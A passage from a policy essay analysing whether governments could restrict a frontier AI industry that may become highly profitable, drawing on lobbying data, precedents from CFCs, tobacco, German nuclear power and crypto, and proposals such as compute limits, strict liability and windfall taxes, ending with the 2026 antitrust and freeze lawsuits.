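His argument is less reassuring about whether governments would restrict AI, because refusing to rescue a company is politically different from causing its losses. A president could blame OpenAI's managers if the company ran out of money, but voters whose pensions shrank would blame the president if a new limit on models made AI shares fall by a third. So a government could sincerely rule out a bailout and still be too afraid of a stock market fall to pass a limit.

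This fear did not stop the Trump administration from imposing export controls on Anthropic in June 2026. At the time, Anthropic was privately held, and its investors learned what their shares were worth only when the company raised money. Its shares have traded daily since November, at a total value of about $1.4 trillion. A similar order now could visibly wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off that value within hours.

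### Hostile voters and divided developers

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a Gallup survey from May, cited by Newsweek, seven in ten opposed an AI data centre in their own area.

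Such polls may have little effect if few people would change their vote over AI, which Eth thought was the case in 2025, "at least for now". He expected Congress to stop making progress on AI rules unless something changed. Data centres changed the politics by turning an abstract worry about technology into a dispute over land, electricity and water, in places where people could vote on it. The industry can no longer rely on voters to overlook AI, but it could regain some of that advantage by building data centres farther from towns or paying more of the local costs.

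Developers also disagree about which rules they want. Leading the Future and Public First spent millions against each other in New York, and Anthropic has paid to oppose the kind of federal freeze some of its competitors' investors want. This division makes it harder for the industry to threaten politicians, because a candidate attacked by one side may get money from the other. AI money helped Bores, for example, far more than it hurt him.

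However, Anthropic's political money should not be counted as money for restricting AI. A company that already publishes safety plans loses little when a law makes its competitors do the same. Citation Needed reports that critics suspect Anthropic of supporting policies that would help its business. Its interests and its stated principles may both favour disclosure, but they could conflict over a limit on its next model, which would cost it far more. The two sides could then reunite to oppose such a limit.

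The division already seems to be narrowing as those who opposed rules shift their position. When Leading the Future chose to target Bores, the Trump administration and the leading AI companies largely agreed that the industry should have as few rules as possible. By June 2026, according to the report republished by Encode AI, the White House had become more interested in regulating frontier models, and OpenAI had moved away from its earlier position.

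### Whether influence has followed profit

Most of this spending came before the developers made a profit. Anthropic announced its $20 million gift in a quarter when it lost about $1.67 billion. OpenAI set lobbying records while its losses grew. Most of Leading the Future's money came from two venture capitalists and the Brockmans, who could afford it whether or not OpenAI made a profit. These donors had large stakes in AI companies, which were rising quickly in value.

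Profit also explains little about which companies spend the most on lobbying. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in its latest reported quarter, far more than any developer that depends on AI sales, but it spent less on lobbying than Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. Most of the rules under discussion apply to companies that build models, so Nvidia had less reason to fear them. Anthropic's lobbying spending more than quadrupled between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, as Washington took more interest in the company.

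A developer making $20 billion a year in profit could spend 1% of it, or $200 million a year, on politics. That is about two and a half times the $79 million that all AI super PACs spent on the 2026 congressional elections. But the industry could already have spent much more if it had expected better results. The $79 million was less than half a day of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and Leading the Future still had just over $20 million when the elections ended.

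## What happened when other profitable industries faced restriction

Profit has been a poor guide to when governments succeeded in restricting an industry. Governments phased out CFC chemicals, which earned little for their largest maker, almost everywhere, while the United States took decades to regulate highly profitable cigarettes. But Germany closed nuclear power stations worth tens of billions of euros to their owners, and American cryptocurrency companies won a favourable law after starting their campaign during a slump.

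### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont, the largest producer, fought back by warning that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. DuPont also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health.

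Consumers and regulators moved against CFCs in spray cans first, and the United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978. DuPont lost about a third of its CFC business, according to Smith (1998). By 1985, it was selling $600 million of CFCs a year, only 2% of its total sales. In the early 1980s, its after-tax operating income from CFCs was about 3% of its CFC revenue. At that margin, $600 million in sales would bring in $18 million.

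British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and the next year DuPont endorsed worldwide limits on CFCs. Its own scientists had concluded that growing CFC production would damage the ozone layer, but the company also had a commercial reason. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them. DuPont had stopped funding research on substitutes because customers wouldn't pay that much while CFCs were legal, but a restriction would create a market for them. DuPont (1986) estimated that companies could introduce substitutes in volume within about five years, given the right incentives. The director of DuPont's CFC division, quoted in the Greenpeace paper *Du Pont*, saw "a tremendous market potential" in the coming rules.

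In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which froze CFC use at 1986 levels from 1989 and required a 50% cut from 1998 (EPA, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, 1988). In 1990, governments agreed to end production by 2000. The world has now phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances (UNEP, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion*, 2022), and the ozone layer should recover fully later this century (Axios, *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"*, 2025).

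DuPont was slow to keep its promise to stop making CFCs if they proved dangerous. In early 1988 it told senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Weeks later, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, it announced a complete phase-out, but it was still making some CFCs in 1995. An AI developer that promises to stop if its models prove dangerous can also decide for itself what counts as proof.

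DuPont also gained less than it had hoped. Electronics manufacturers began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions and no longer needed DuPont's most profitable CFC. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

### Tobacco

By the early 1950s, studies of patients and experiments on mice had produced strong evidence that smoking caused cancer. The heads of the major American tobacco companies met in December 1953 to plan a joint response, according to CDC's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014). They founded a research body whose first head publicly questioned the evidence, and the industry went on denying the harm for decades.

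In January 1964, a committee appointed by the U.S. Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The industry was then selling about $8 billion of tobacco a year. It supported 400,000 farmers, and the states and the federal government together collected more than $3 billion a year in tobacco taxes, according to Time's *Tobacco Still Smoking*. Cigarette sales fell but returned to the previous year's level before the end of 1964. R. J. Reynolds, the industry leader, made $31 million in one quarter (Time's *Tobacco Back to High Levels* (1964)).

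Congress responded in 1965 by requiring a label warning that smoking "may be hazardous". The same law barred the Federal Trade Commission from taking new action against cigarette advertising for four years. Even the ban on broadcast advertising that followed in 1971 helped the companies in one way. Broadcasters had been required to give free airtime to anti-smoking messages to balance cigarette advertisements. That requirement ended when the advertisements stopped, and cigarette consumption rose.

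The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court struck down its rule in 2000. Congress gave the agency that power in 2009, though not the power to ban cigarettes or remove all their nicotine. Philip Morris, which had about half the American market, supported the bill. Its main competitors opposed the bill because they feared that tight limits on marketing would protect Philip Morris's lead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009).

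About 40% of American adults smoked in 1964, and about 20% did fifty years later. Cigarettes are still profitable and still kill more than 480,000 Americans a year, according to PBS's *This surgeon general's famous report alerted Americans to the deadly dangers*.

Tobacco also shows that early restrictions may not last. In the first two decades of the twentieth century, when the industry was much smaller, 15 US states banned the sale, manufacture, possession or use of cigarettes. Supporters of the bans worried mostly about morals and the young, since nobody yet had good evidence that smoking caused cancer. By the end of the 1920s, the states had repealed all these bans.

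### Nuclear power in Germany

Germany's government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power slowly. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. The extension was worth around €73 billion (about €6 billion a year) in extra profit to the energy companies, according to *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), an essay on whether protests could slow AI.

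In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Large protests followed in Germany, and Merkel's party faced a threat from the Greens in state elections. Within days she suspended the extension of reactor lifetimes, and by the summer parliament had voted to close every German nuclear plant. The last three shut in April 2023, even though energy prices had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine.

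The owners went to court. The Swedish energy company Vattenfall alone sought €4.7 billion. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies a total of about €2.4 billion, roughly 3% of what they had stood to gain from the extension.

Germany closed its nuclear plants although none had failed. Coal replaced some of the lost electricity, and its air pollution kills far more people than nuclear power does. The closures are good evidence that a government can override a profitable industry, but not that it will choose the right industry to restrict.

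### Cryptocurrency in the United States

The exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, leaving customers unable to withdraw about $8 billion. In June 2023 the SEC sued Coinbase, the largest American exchange, for operating without registration. Coinbase lost $2.6 billion in 2022 and made less than $100 million in 2023.

Despite its losses, it helped fund the industry's main political network, Fairshake, which spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. In February 2025 the SEC dropped its case. In July, Congress passed a law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. The law requires issuers to hold a dollar of safe assets for each dollar of tokens. The industry had wanted such federal rules because they made the tokens respectable.

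The campaign money probably helped, but Donald Trump's election mattered at least as much. He had promised to support the industry, and his family had crypto businesses. The opposition was also weak, because people who had lost money were scattered and many still owned cryptocurrency and wanted its price to rise. The industry's spending was much less effective in the 2026 midterms, when crypto and AI committees lost most of the competitive races they entered.

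### What made the difference

| Industry | Size or profit when restriction was proposed | From strong evidence of harm to binding rules | Substitute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | $600 million of sales a year at DuPont, at a low profit | 4 years from the ozone hole, 15 from the first theory | Yes, but expensive | Worldwide phase-out |
| Tobacco | $8 billion of sales a year in the United States, at a high profit | About 18 years to the broadcast ban, 56 to FDA regulation | None that satisfied smokers | Restricted, still profitable |
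| German nuclear power | About €73 billion of extra profit expected | A few months after Fukushima | Other sources of electricity | Closed by 2023 |
| American cryptocurrency | Coinbase had just lost $2.6 billion | Less than 3 years from FTX's collapse | Banks and payment cards | Rules the industry wanted |

Substitutes made the CFC phase-out much easier, because DuPont could expect to earn more from the new chemicals than from the old ones. Harrison points out that frontier AI models have no obvious substitute. This is less of a problem for customers than it sounds, because a cap on new models would let them keep using existing ones, much as the Montreal Protocol began with a freeze. It is a bigger problem for developers, because DuPont supported the freeze with plans to sell the new chemicals, whereas a cap on AI would forbid the developers' next product.

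Visible harm also speeds up restriction. Maxwell and Briscoe think the frightening image of a "hole" in the ozone layer drew attention that a gradual decline in ozone never could have. The harm from smoking was harder to see because lung cancer appears decades after a person starts, and in 1966 only 40% of Americans thought smoking was a major cause of it. FTX's collapse was as sudden as the Fukushima nuclear accident, but it hurt mainly FTX's own customers and investors, so the public had less to fear from another such collapse.

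Companies fight hardest for the products they depend on financially. DuPont said in 1992 that ending CFC production "would have no meaningful impact on our financial results". No cigarette company could have said that about cigarettes in 1964, although several had begun to buy other businesses. Google and Meta resemble DuPont because they earn most of their money from advertising. Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to the cigarette makers because they depend on selling AI.

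Business rivalry can give a restriction powerful supporters. American CFC producers had lost sales when the United States banned CFCs in spray cans while European companies kept selling them, so DuPont wanted any new limits to apply to all producers. Banks, worried about losing deposits, helped persuade Congress to forbid stablecoin issuers from paying interest. Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances coalitions of "the green and the greedy". The AI developer with the best model might join one if a cap stopped its competitors from catching up, although the cap would then protect its lead. Philip Morris's competitors feared in 2009 that tobacco regulation would protect Philip Morris in the same way.

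Germany could act within months because opponents of nuclear power had been organising since the 1970s. They had a party that had already served in government and a phase-out law that parliament had weakened the year before. The Fukushima nuclear accident gave them the chance to restore the law. FTX's customers had no comparable movement, party or law.

Four cases can't show which of these factors matters most. Nearly all of them favoured restriction for CFCs and very few did for tobacco, so the outcomes could have been the same even if only one factor mattered. The four industries were also chosen because their outcomes differ, so they can't show how often restriction succeeds. Lists like this tend to leave out technologies that governments stopped before anyone could build a profitable industry on them.

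### The debate over using these cases for AI

Harrison was replying to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who asks in his book *The Coming Wave* whether people have ever said no to a technology like AI. Suleyman compares AI with electricity and the printing press, which eventually spread everywhere. Harrison thinks this is the wrong comparison because individual inventors developed those technologies, while a few rich companies are building frontier AI amid rivalry between governments. He prefers to compare AI with technologies that had similar commercial and political pressures behind them, such as nuclear power, CFCs and genetically modified crops, and argues that protesters sometimes overcame those pressures.

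Harrison thinks the protesters raised the chance of Germany's phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points and the chance of stricter international CFC rules by 1 to 10 percentage points. These are personal judgements after two to four hours of research on each case, and he discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. AI activists disagree about whether to copy the climate movement and seek mass support, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*.

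Harrison overstates what the United States would have gained by carrying out the Montreal Protocol alone. He puts the gain at roughly $3.5 trillion, at a cost of $21 billion, but in the EPA's analysis that figure assumes other countries take part, and the gain from acting alone is about $1.4 trillion. His argument still holds, because even $1.4 trillion is 65 times the cost. No government has a comparable estimate for limiting AI.

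A commenter named Mikhail objected that none of the companies in Harrison's cases had been willing to spend "potentially dozens of billions of dollars on lobbying". Harrison replied that what companies could spend differs from what they do spend. American biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, which he thought was probably more than AI companies were spending in 2023.

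In his essay, Harrison reassured readers that OpenAI was worth about $30 billion and Anthropic about $5 billion, far less than the oil companies that climate protesters had faced. That comparison is out of date. Anthropic is now worth about $1.4 trillion, more than the $1 trillion he gave for all the largest oil companies together. But Mikhail's figure is hard to take literally, because all US industries together spent about $4.4 billion on federal lobbying in 2024, and the supply of lobbyists and advertising space is limited. Crypto, which Harrison did not consider, is a more worrying precedent because $130 million may have been enough to hold off restrictions.

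Mikhail also argued that politicians will treat AI like CFCs only if scientists clearly agree that it threatens human survival. The history supports this less than he suggests. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole, and the decisive measurements came soon after. With tobacco, leading public health scientists called the evidence of harm overwhelming in 1959, 12 years before the ban on broadcast advertising.

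A more serious difficulty, raised by another commenter, is that people used CFCs, nuclear power and cigarettes for years before governments restricted them, but a dangerous enough AI might leave no time to correct the mistake. The closest precedent in Harrison's essay for acting earlier is an experiment in reflecting sunlight to cool the earth, which Harvard researchers put on hold about a month after environmental groups and the Saami Council, an indigenous organisation, objected. But a university would lose much less by cancelling a test than a company would by cancelling a product.

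Rich companies backed genetically modified crops, and no disaster had turned people against them. Harrison's companion study, *Go Mobilize?*, treats the protests against the crops as a useful precedent for AI. By 1999, European governments had in effect stopped approving new modified crops. American farmers kept planting them and now grow more than 70 million hectares, compared with 0.1 million in Europe. Europe could keep the crops out of its own fields, but if it alone limited AI, it would still be exposed to any dangerous model built elsewhere.

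## Policies for an industry that may become rich

Some proposals for governing an AI industry that may become rich would restrict developers before they make large profits. Others would let the companies get rich but stop them from turning their wealth into political power. A third group would tax the profits or make companies pay for the harm their systems cause.

### Limits on computing power

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes two limits on AI computation, measured in FLOP, the individual calculations that chips perform. Training a model could use no more than 10²⁷ FLOP, which would limit how capable it could become, and an AI system could run at no more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which would limit how fast it could work.

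Aguirre roughly estimates that 100 of the newest Nvidia chips of early 2025 cost about $5 million and together run at 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. The speed limit would therefore allow about 10,000 of those chips, which would cost about $500 million. At full speed, they would reach the training limit in about four months.

Aguirre would enforce the limits through the chips. This is practical because one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the circuit patterns on advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Manufacturers could build in locks like those that let people disable a stolen phone. A regulator could license a fixed amount of computing at a time, after which the chips would stop until it granted more. Manufacturers could limit the size of a cluster by making chips connect only to others on an approved list. Inspectors could check where a chip is by timing its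 reply to a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres.

Under the plan, the American government would first ask companies to stop any training run likely to exceed the limit. The request would cover every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American-made chips. Within about a year, developers would have to register all runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and operators of large clusters would need regular permission to keep running them. The United States, China and other chipmaking countries would then negotiate a treaty and create an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. If other countries refused to take similar steps, the United States could lift its own pause.

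When Aguirre wrote, no developer had trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP. Some probably have since, because compute budgets have grown several-fold, so the limit might now fall below models already on sale. Better methods would also weaken it. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed to recognise images at a given level of accuracy fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same is true of language models, the agency would have to lower the limit about a hundredfold in five years, to 10²⁵ FLOP, to keep it at the same level of capability. Aguirre now asks only for registration at 10²⁵ FLOP.

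A fixed numerical limit leaves officials less room to favour a company than a judgement about whether a model is safe would. But companies could lobby over every revision to the limit, and the leading developer would gain most from one set just above its own best model.

Aguirre also supports a stricter plan, *A Narrow Path*, which would put all frontier development under one international body and ban some kinds of AI. He thinks it would take even more political will. The plan would leave private companies with no frontier research to profit from. But the international body might still become attached to its own projects, and it would have no competitors to complain if it broke the rules.

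Brad Carson, who helps run the Public First political network, calls Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* "an essential guide to a better future" on the essay's website, *We must not build AI to replace humans*. But Alex Bores, the candidate Public First spent the most on, had co-written a law that was much milder than the essay's proposals and relied mainly on disclosure.

### Strict liability for the most capable systems

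Aguirre accepts that a model trained within his limits could still be dangerous, so he also proposes strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay for harm its system caused even if it had been careful. Companies usually owe damages only if someone shows that they were careless or sold a faulty product, but American law already applies strict liability to people who handle explosives.

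The rule would cover systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at the same time. A victim could collect full damages from any company that shared responsibility, and the companies would have to divide the bill among themselves. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system lacked one of the three properties or was safe and controllable, or by staying well below the compute limits, at no more than 10²⁶ FLOP for training. By Aguirre's definitions, GPT-4 was general, but it was not autonomous, and it was not expert enough to qualify as highly capable. Later coding agents can work for hours with little supervision and match experts at many tasks, so strict liability might already apply to the products that earn Anthropic much of its money.

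Legislators could pass such a law without first writing detailed technical standards, which would save time. The European Union's AI Act took effect about three and a half years after it was proposed. The weakness is that developers would help decide which of their own products are exempt, because Aguirre would have groups of companies, working with governments and nonprofits, develop the standards for "narrow" or "passive" systems.

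Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which is an expected cost of $10 billion. A company worth $1.4 trillion can't lose more than that, so it has reason to count the risk as only $1.4 billion. A poorer company would count it as even less. Personal liability for executives would add some deterrence, but only if courts could still function after the disaster.

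### An early agency and a divided industry

Callander would let the industry grow but weaken the link between its market power and its political power. One way is to have an independent agency regulate AI. Once Congress has created an agency, cutting the agency's legal powers usually takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, because a minority can block most bills. A company would have to try to influence the agency instead. Regulators who deal with an industry every day can come to serve its interests, which economists call capture.

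Callander thinks a new agency that deals only with AI would be harder to capture. His example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, and he asks how finance would look if the bureau had existed before then. A smaller step is to assign AI to an existing agency in advance, so that companies can't choose the most lenient one. Legislators would also need to decide whether lawyers, economists or engineers should run the agency.

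But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director ordered staff to stop nearly all their work, even though Congress had not repealed the law that created it. The 60-vote rule protects an agency's powers but doesn't require a president to appoint people who will use them. The rule also makes an AI agency hard to create.

It is also not obvious that an agency for one industry is harder to capture than one that covers many. Its staff would hear mostly from AI companies, and its engineers could earn far more by leaving to work for one. Callander's stronger point is that the industry will have more say in the agency's initial powers, funding and staff if Congress waits to set it up.

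His second remedy is to divide the industry so that no company has every source of political power. Regulators could separate the businesses with the most money from those with many jobs or a message the public likes. They might bar a company that trains models from the data centre business, which employs construction workers, and from offering apps that teachers enjoy using. The company would then have plenty of money but fewer voters on its side. Callander also hopes that companies with different interests would lobby against each other and thereby reveal what they know about the technology.

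Anthropic already rents most of its compute from other companies, but they haven't become its political opponents, since the largest of them also own shares in it. To separate AI developers from their suppliers and customers, regulators would have to restrict shareholdings and long contracts as well as direct ownership. Even then, data-centre builders would want more training and app makers would want better models, so both would still have reason to oppose a limit on the next model. Separation would help more with rules on prices or safety testing, where the companies' interests differ more.

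The companies would also lobby to reunite. The United States separated commercial banks from investment banks in 1933 and removed most of the barrier in 1999, after years of pressure from the banks. Separation might also stop Anthropic from becoming rich at all, because it would lose Claude Code, the product that does most to keep its customers from leaving.

### Taxes, pledges and public funds

Governments could instead let the companies get rich and take a share through a windfall tax, which applies only to unusually high profits. A 20% tax on annual operating profit above $20 billion, for example, would take $6 billion from a company that made $50 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI would pay nothing at present, so they have little reason to fight such a tax now and would have much more reason later. If the law let companies deduct research spending, they could lower their bill by doing more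 research, and the government would be subsidising AI development even if it was worried about the pace.

In a windfall pledge, a company promises in advance to give away part of any enormous profit. OpenAI adopted something similar in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled it. It dropped the limit when it restructured in 2025 and gave the nonprofit an ordinary stake instead. That stake could still be worth a great deal, but a pledge is a weak substitute for a tax if the company can renegotiate it once huge profits look likely.

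Aguirre suggests that governments tax AI companies and invest some of the money in a public fund, which would hold the companies' shares and pay dividends to citizens. This would spread the gains, but it would also give governments and voters a reason to protect the companies. A 5% stake in Anthropic would have been worth about $70 billion in early December 2026. A limit on new models that halved the share price would cost a fund with that stake about $35 billion, and people would notice their smaller dividends. Aguirre wants to cap AI first, which would reduce the conflict, but the fund would still lose money if the agency later had to tighten the cap.

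Taxes can make a government depend on an industry even without a public fund, as tobacco revenue may have done in the 1960s. A tax on training compute would at least discourage training directly, but the treasury would still lose income if training stopped. Governments could reduce their dependence by spending the money on temporary projects rather than pensions, which are harder to cut. A public fund could also buy shares across the whole economy instead of only in AI companies.

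### Insurance, disclosure and government buying

Gertz and Kilcrease doubt that rigid rules can keep up with AI, and want governments to make safety profitable. They want legislators to decide in advance who is liable when someone misuses an AI system or it behaves in ways its developer did not intend, rather than leave the question to years of court cases. Clear liability would help insurers set prices. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more.

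A company with $20 billion in annual profit could pay a $1 billion insurance premium with 5% of it, while one with OpenAI's losses would have to ask its investors for the money. But insurers have little experience to draw on in pricing an AI disaster, and some already exclude AI from their general policies. When legislators clarify AI companies' liability, the companies might also persuade them to limit it. Since 1957, American nuclear law has both required insurance and capped what the industry must pay for an accident.

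Gertz and Kilcrease also want more transparency, so that customers and investors can favour safer developers. Listed companies already have to publish quarterly accounts and warn investors about serious risks. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic comes from disclosures made under these rules, including its warning that AI may soon greatly accelerate its research. But the rules exist to protect investors, so a company can describe a danger to everyone as a risk to its business. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus mentions the threat to human survival only briefly and plays down how much the company would pay for safety. OpenAI, which has put off its listing, does not yet have to make these disclosures. Gertz and Kilcrease would require developers, including unlisted ones, to tell the government about the most severe risks.

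They also want governments to use their position as customers. A large buyer can demand secure and well-tested models, and Gertz and Kilcrease expect governments and businesses to care more about safety than consumers do. A government's influence as a customer shrinks as developers grow. The Defense Department's 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, about as much as the company took in each day in the third quarter of 2026.

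Governments could gain more influence through data centre approvals, to which Gertz and Kilcrease would attach basic safety and security conditions. A company that had spent billions on a site would find it hard to ignore these conditions, but a local government counting on the site's jobs and taxes would find it hard to enforce them. Governments also come to depend on the AI they buy, and an army that relies on a model will not want another part of the government to restrict it.

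### What a training limit would do to earnings

A limit on training that bound every developer could make them more profitable at first. It would immediately reduce the cost of the next model, while earnings from the current one would fall only as competitors caught up. President Trump, by contrast, asked in September 2026 why AI leaders would want rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

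Anthropic doesn't disclose in its filing how much of its compute spending goes to research, but the research share was probably at least $6.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $26 billion at an annual rate.

**Assumptions: Anthropic's revenue, usage and costs stay at their third-quarter rates, without the donation charges. A worldwide limit halves its research compute. Competitors catch up, and prices fall by 15% in the second year and 30% in the third.**

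| Billions of dollars a year | Revenue | Operating result if the saved compute costs nothing | Operating result if Anthropic must still pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the limit | 68.0 | +5.6 | +5.6 |
| First year | 68.0 | +18.6 | +5.6 |
| Second year | 57.8 | +8.4 | −4.6 |
| Third year | 47.6 | −1.8 | −14.8 |

In the first year, the limit more than triples Anthropic's profit and almost makes it highly profitable. By the third year, it loses money even though its research spending is still half what it was. It could cut research further, since it would no longer need to race to build a larger model, but it would also have little left to charge extra for.

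The last column matters because of Anthropic's compute commitments. The company could probably save money first by not renewing short-term compute, which cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter. But it owes $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year from October 2026, mostly for compute. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it was using compute at a rate of only about $40 billion a year. Its sales need to grow fast to fill the new capacity, and a limit on better models would make that harder.

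If Anthropic halved its research, it could use the spare chips to serve customers, which would almost double the computing available for them. But other developers would do the same, and with so much new capacity for sale at once, prices might fall sooner than assumed in the table.

Aguirre's limit might save much less than half. It applies to the computing used to produce each model, and he does not count trial models that researchers discard. If final training runs take 10% to 23% of Anthropic's research compute, as at the developers Epoch AI studied, stopping only those runs would save between $2.5 billion and $6 billion a year. The company could spend that money on experiments to build better models within the limit, so the research race would continue.

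The treatment of existing models could matter even more. If a developer had already passed the limit and could keep selling its model, competitors could not legally build one as large. They couldn't get around the rule by training a smaller model on the large one's answers, because Aguirre counts the compute used for both. The developer would keep its advantage until better methods let competitors match its model with less compute. If it had to withdraw the model, it would lose that advantage at once.

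Developers might well support some limits. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. That fits its financial interest, because slowing alone would save research costs but lose it customers to competitors. OpenAI, with its much larger losses, might gain even more from a shared limit at first. Both companies would have strong reason to oppose a limit that applied only to American companies or required developers to withdraw their best models.

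Shareholders and suppliers have less to gain from a limit. Even the first year's $18.6 billion would be only about 1.3% of Anthropic's $1.4 trillion value, and investors who paid that price are counting on growth that a limit could prevent. Halving research would also cut Anthropic's need for compute by about a third. Nvidia and the cloud companies would lose those sales, with no research savings to offset them, and they have the money to oppose a limit. Anthropic's founders control just over half of the ordinary shareholder vote, so they could support a limit against their investors' wishes, but Anthropic would still have to pay its suppliers.

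### The lawsuits of 2026

AI developers may break the law if they agree to slow down together. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow its progress and improve safety. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California. They allege an illegal agreement that would give subscribers less for their money, and they want to represent other subscribers nationwide.

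The subscribers also point to a July statement in which senior staff at several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called for government support. Huamani reports that the subscribers object to competitors deciding together to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade but allows them to reach similar decisions separately, so a central question is whether the four executives agreed to anything. Their public praise for an idea is weak evidence of an agreement unless they also made private commitments. If they did agree, good intentions might not protect them from liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

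In the example above, a shared limit gave Anthropic an extra $13 billion in its first year without improving its products. A court would therefore have good reason to ask whether companies that agreed to cut research were protecting the public or their profits.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies cooperate free of antitrust law. Trump also rejected the calls for regulation but said he would form an AI task force.

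Gertz and Kilcrease had suggested a more modest remedy in May, which was for regulators to publish guidance on when AI companies may share information and coordinate on safety. Guidance could protect a discussion of how to test for dangerous abilities, but relying on it for an agreement about how fast to release models would be much riskier. A limit set by law would avoid that risk, because companies that obey the same law have not made a deal with each other.

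On November 12, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a second lawsuit, asking for nearly the opposite. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a state court in San Francisco, and want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The nonprofits cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' admissions that the technology could one day destroy humanity, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

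The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows people to sue over unlawful business practices. Their complaint names five practices, including AI that improves itself and the development of AGI or superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The nonprofits argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computers. To show that they were harmed, they say they had to divert resources from other work. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

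The nonprofits will find it much harder to win than to get into court. They have to persuade a judge that building a more capable model is already unlawful, although California's legislators have chosen to regulate frontier AI mainly through disclosure. The judge would also have to decide which models to forbid and when the freeze should end, without an agency to measure compute or inspect data centres.

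The lawsuit does have an advantage over liability as a way of restraining rich companies, because the nonprofits are asking for a court order, which a company can't escape by paying damages. An order would also stop all the defendants at the same time without any agreement between them. But Chinese developers and any American company the nonprofits had not sued would be free to continue.

### If profits come, if they do not, and if one company fails

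Nobody can yet be sure that the profits will arrive, so governments have to choose policies that might meet very different industries.

| Policy | If large profits come | If they do not | If one developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | Suppliers and shareholders fight it harder | Opponents have less money, but governments may not want to hurt a weak industry | It also binds whoever buys the chips |
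| Strict liability | Companies can pay for large harms | Companies may go bankrupt before they pay | Victims wait with other creditors, or sue a partner |
| Dedicated AI agency | It faces more pressure and better-paid offers to its staff | It can still inspect dangerous models | It could supervise the sale of the models |
| Separate companies | Money and voters are less likely to be on the same side | Developers lose products that might have saved them | Less of the industry fails at once |
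| Windfall tax or public fund | It raises money and gives the state a stake | It raises little or nothing | The fund loses its shares in the company |
| Disclosure and careful buying | Government contracts matter less to companies | A struggling company has more reason to hide bad news | Regulators may get a warning, and a government with several suppliers can switch |

Policies that depend on AI companies' money, such as liability, are weakest when the companies are struggling. A struggling developer might release a model before finishing its safety tests because it needs the sales, and then be unable to pay for the damage. Governments that rely on liability would do better to require insurance before a release, while the developer can still pay the premium.

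A compute limit and an agency can work even if the industry makes no profit, but they require political support, so starting early is more valuable if large profits are coming. If they are not, starting early sacrifices less than it might seem, because a limit would mostly forbid training runs that the companies could no longer afford.

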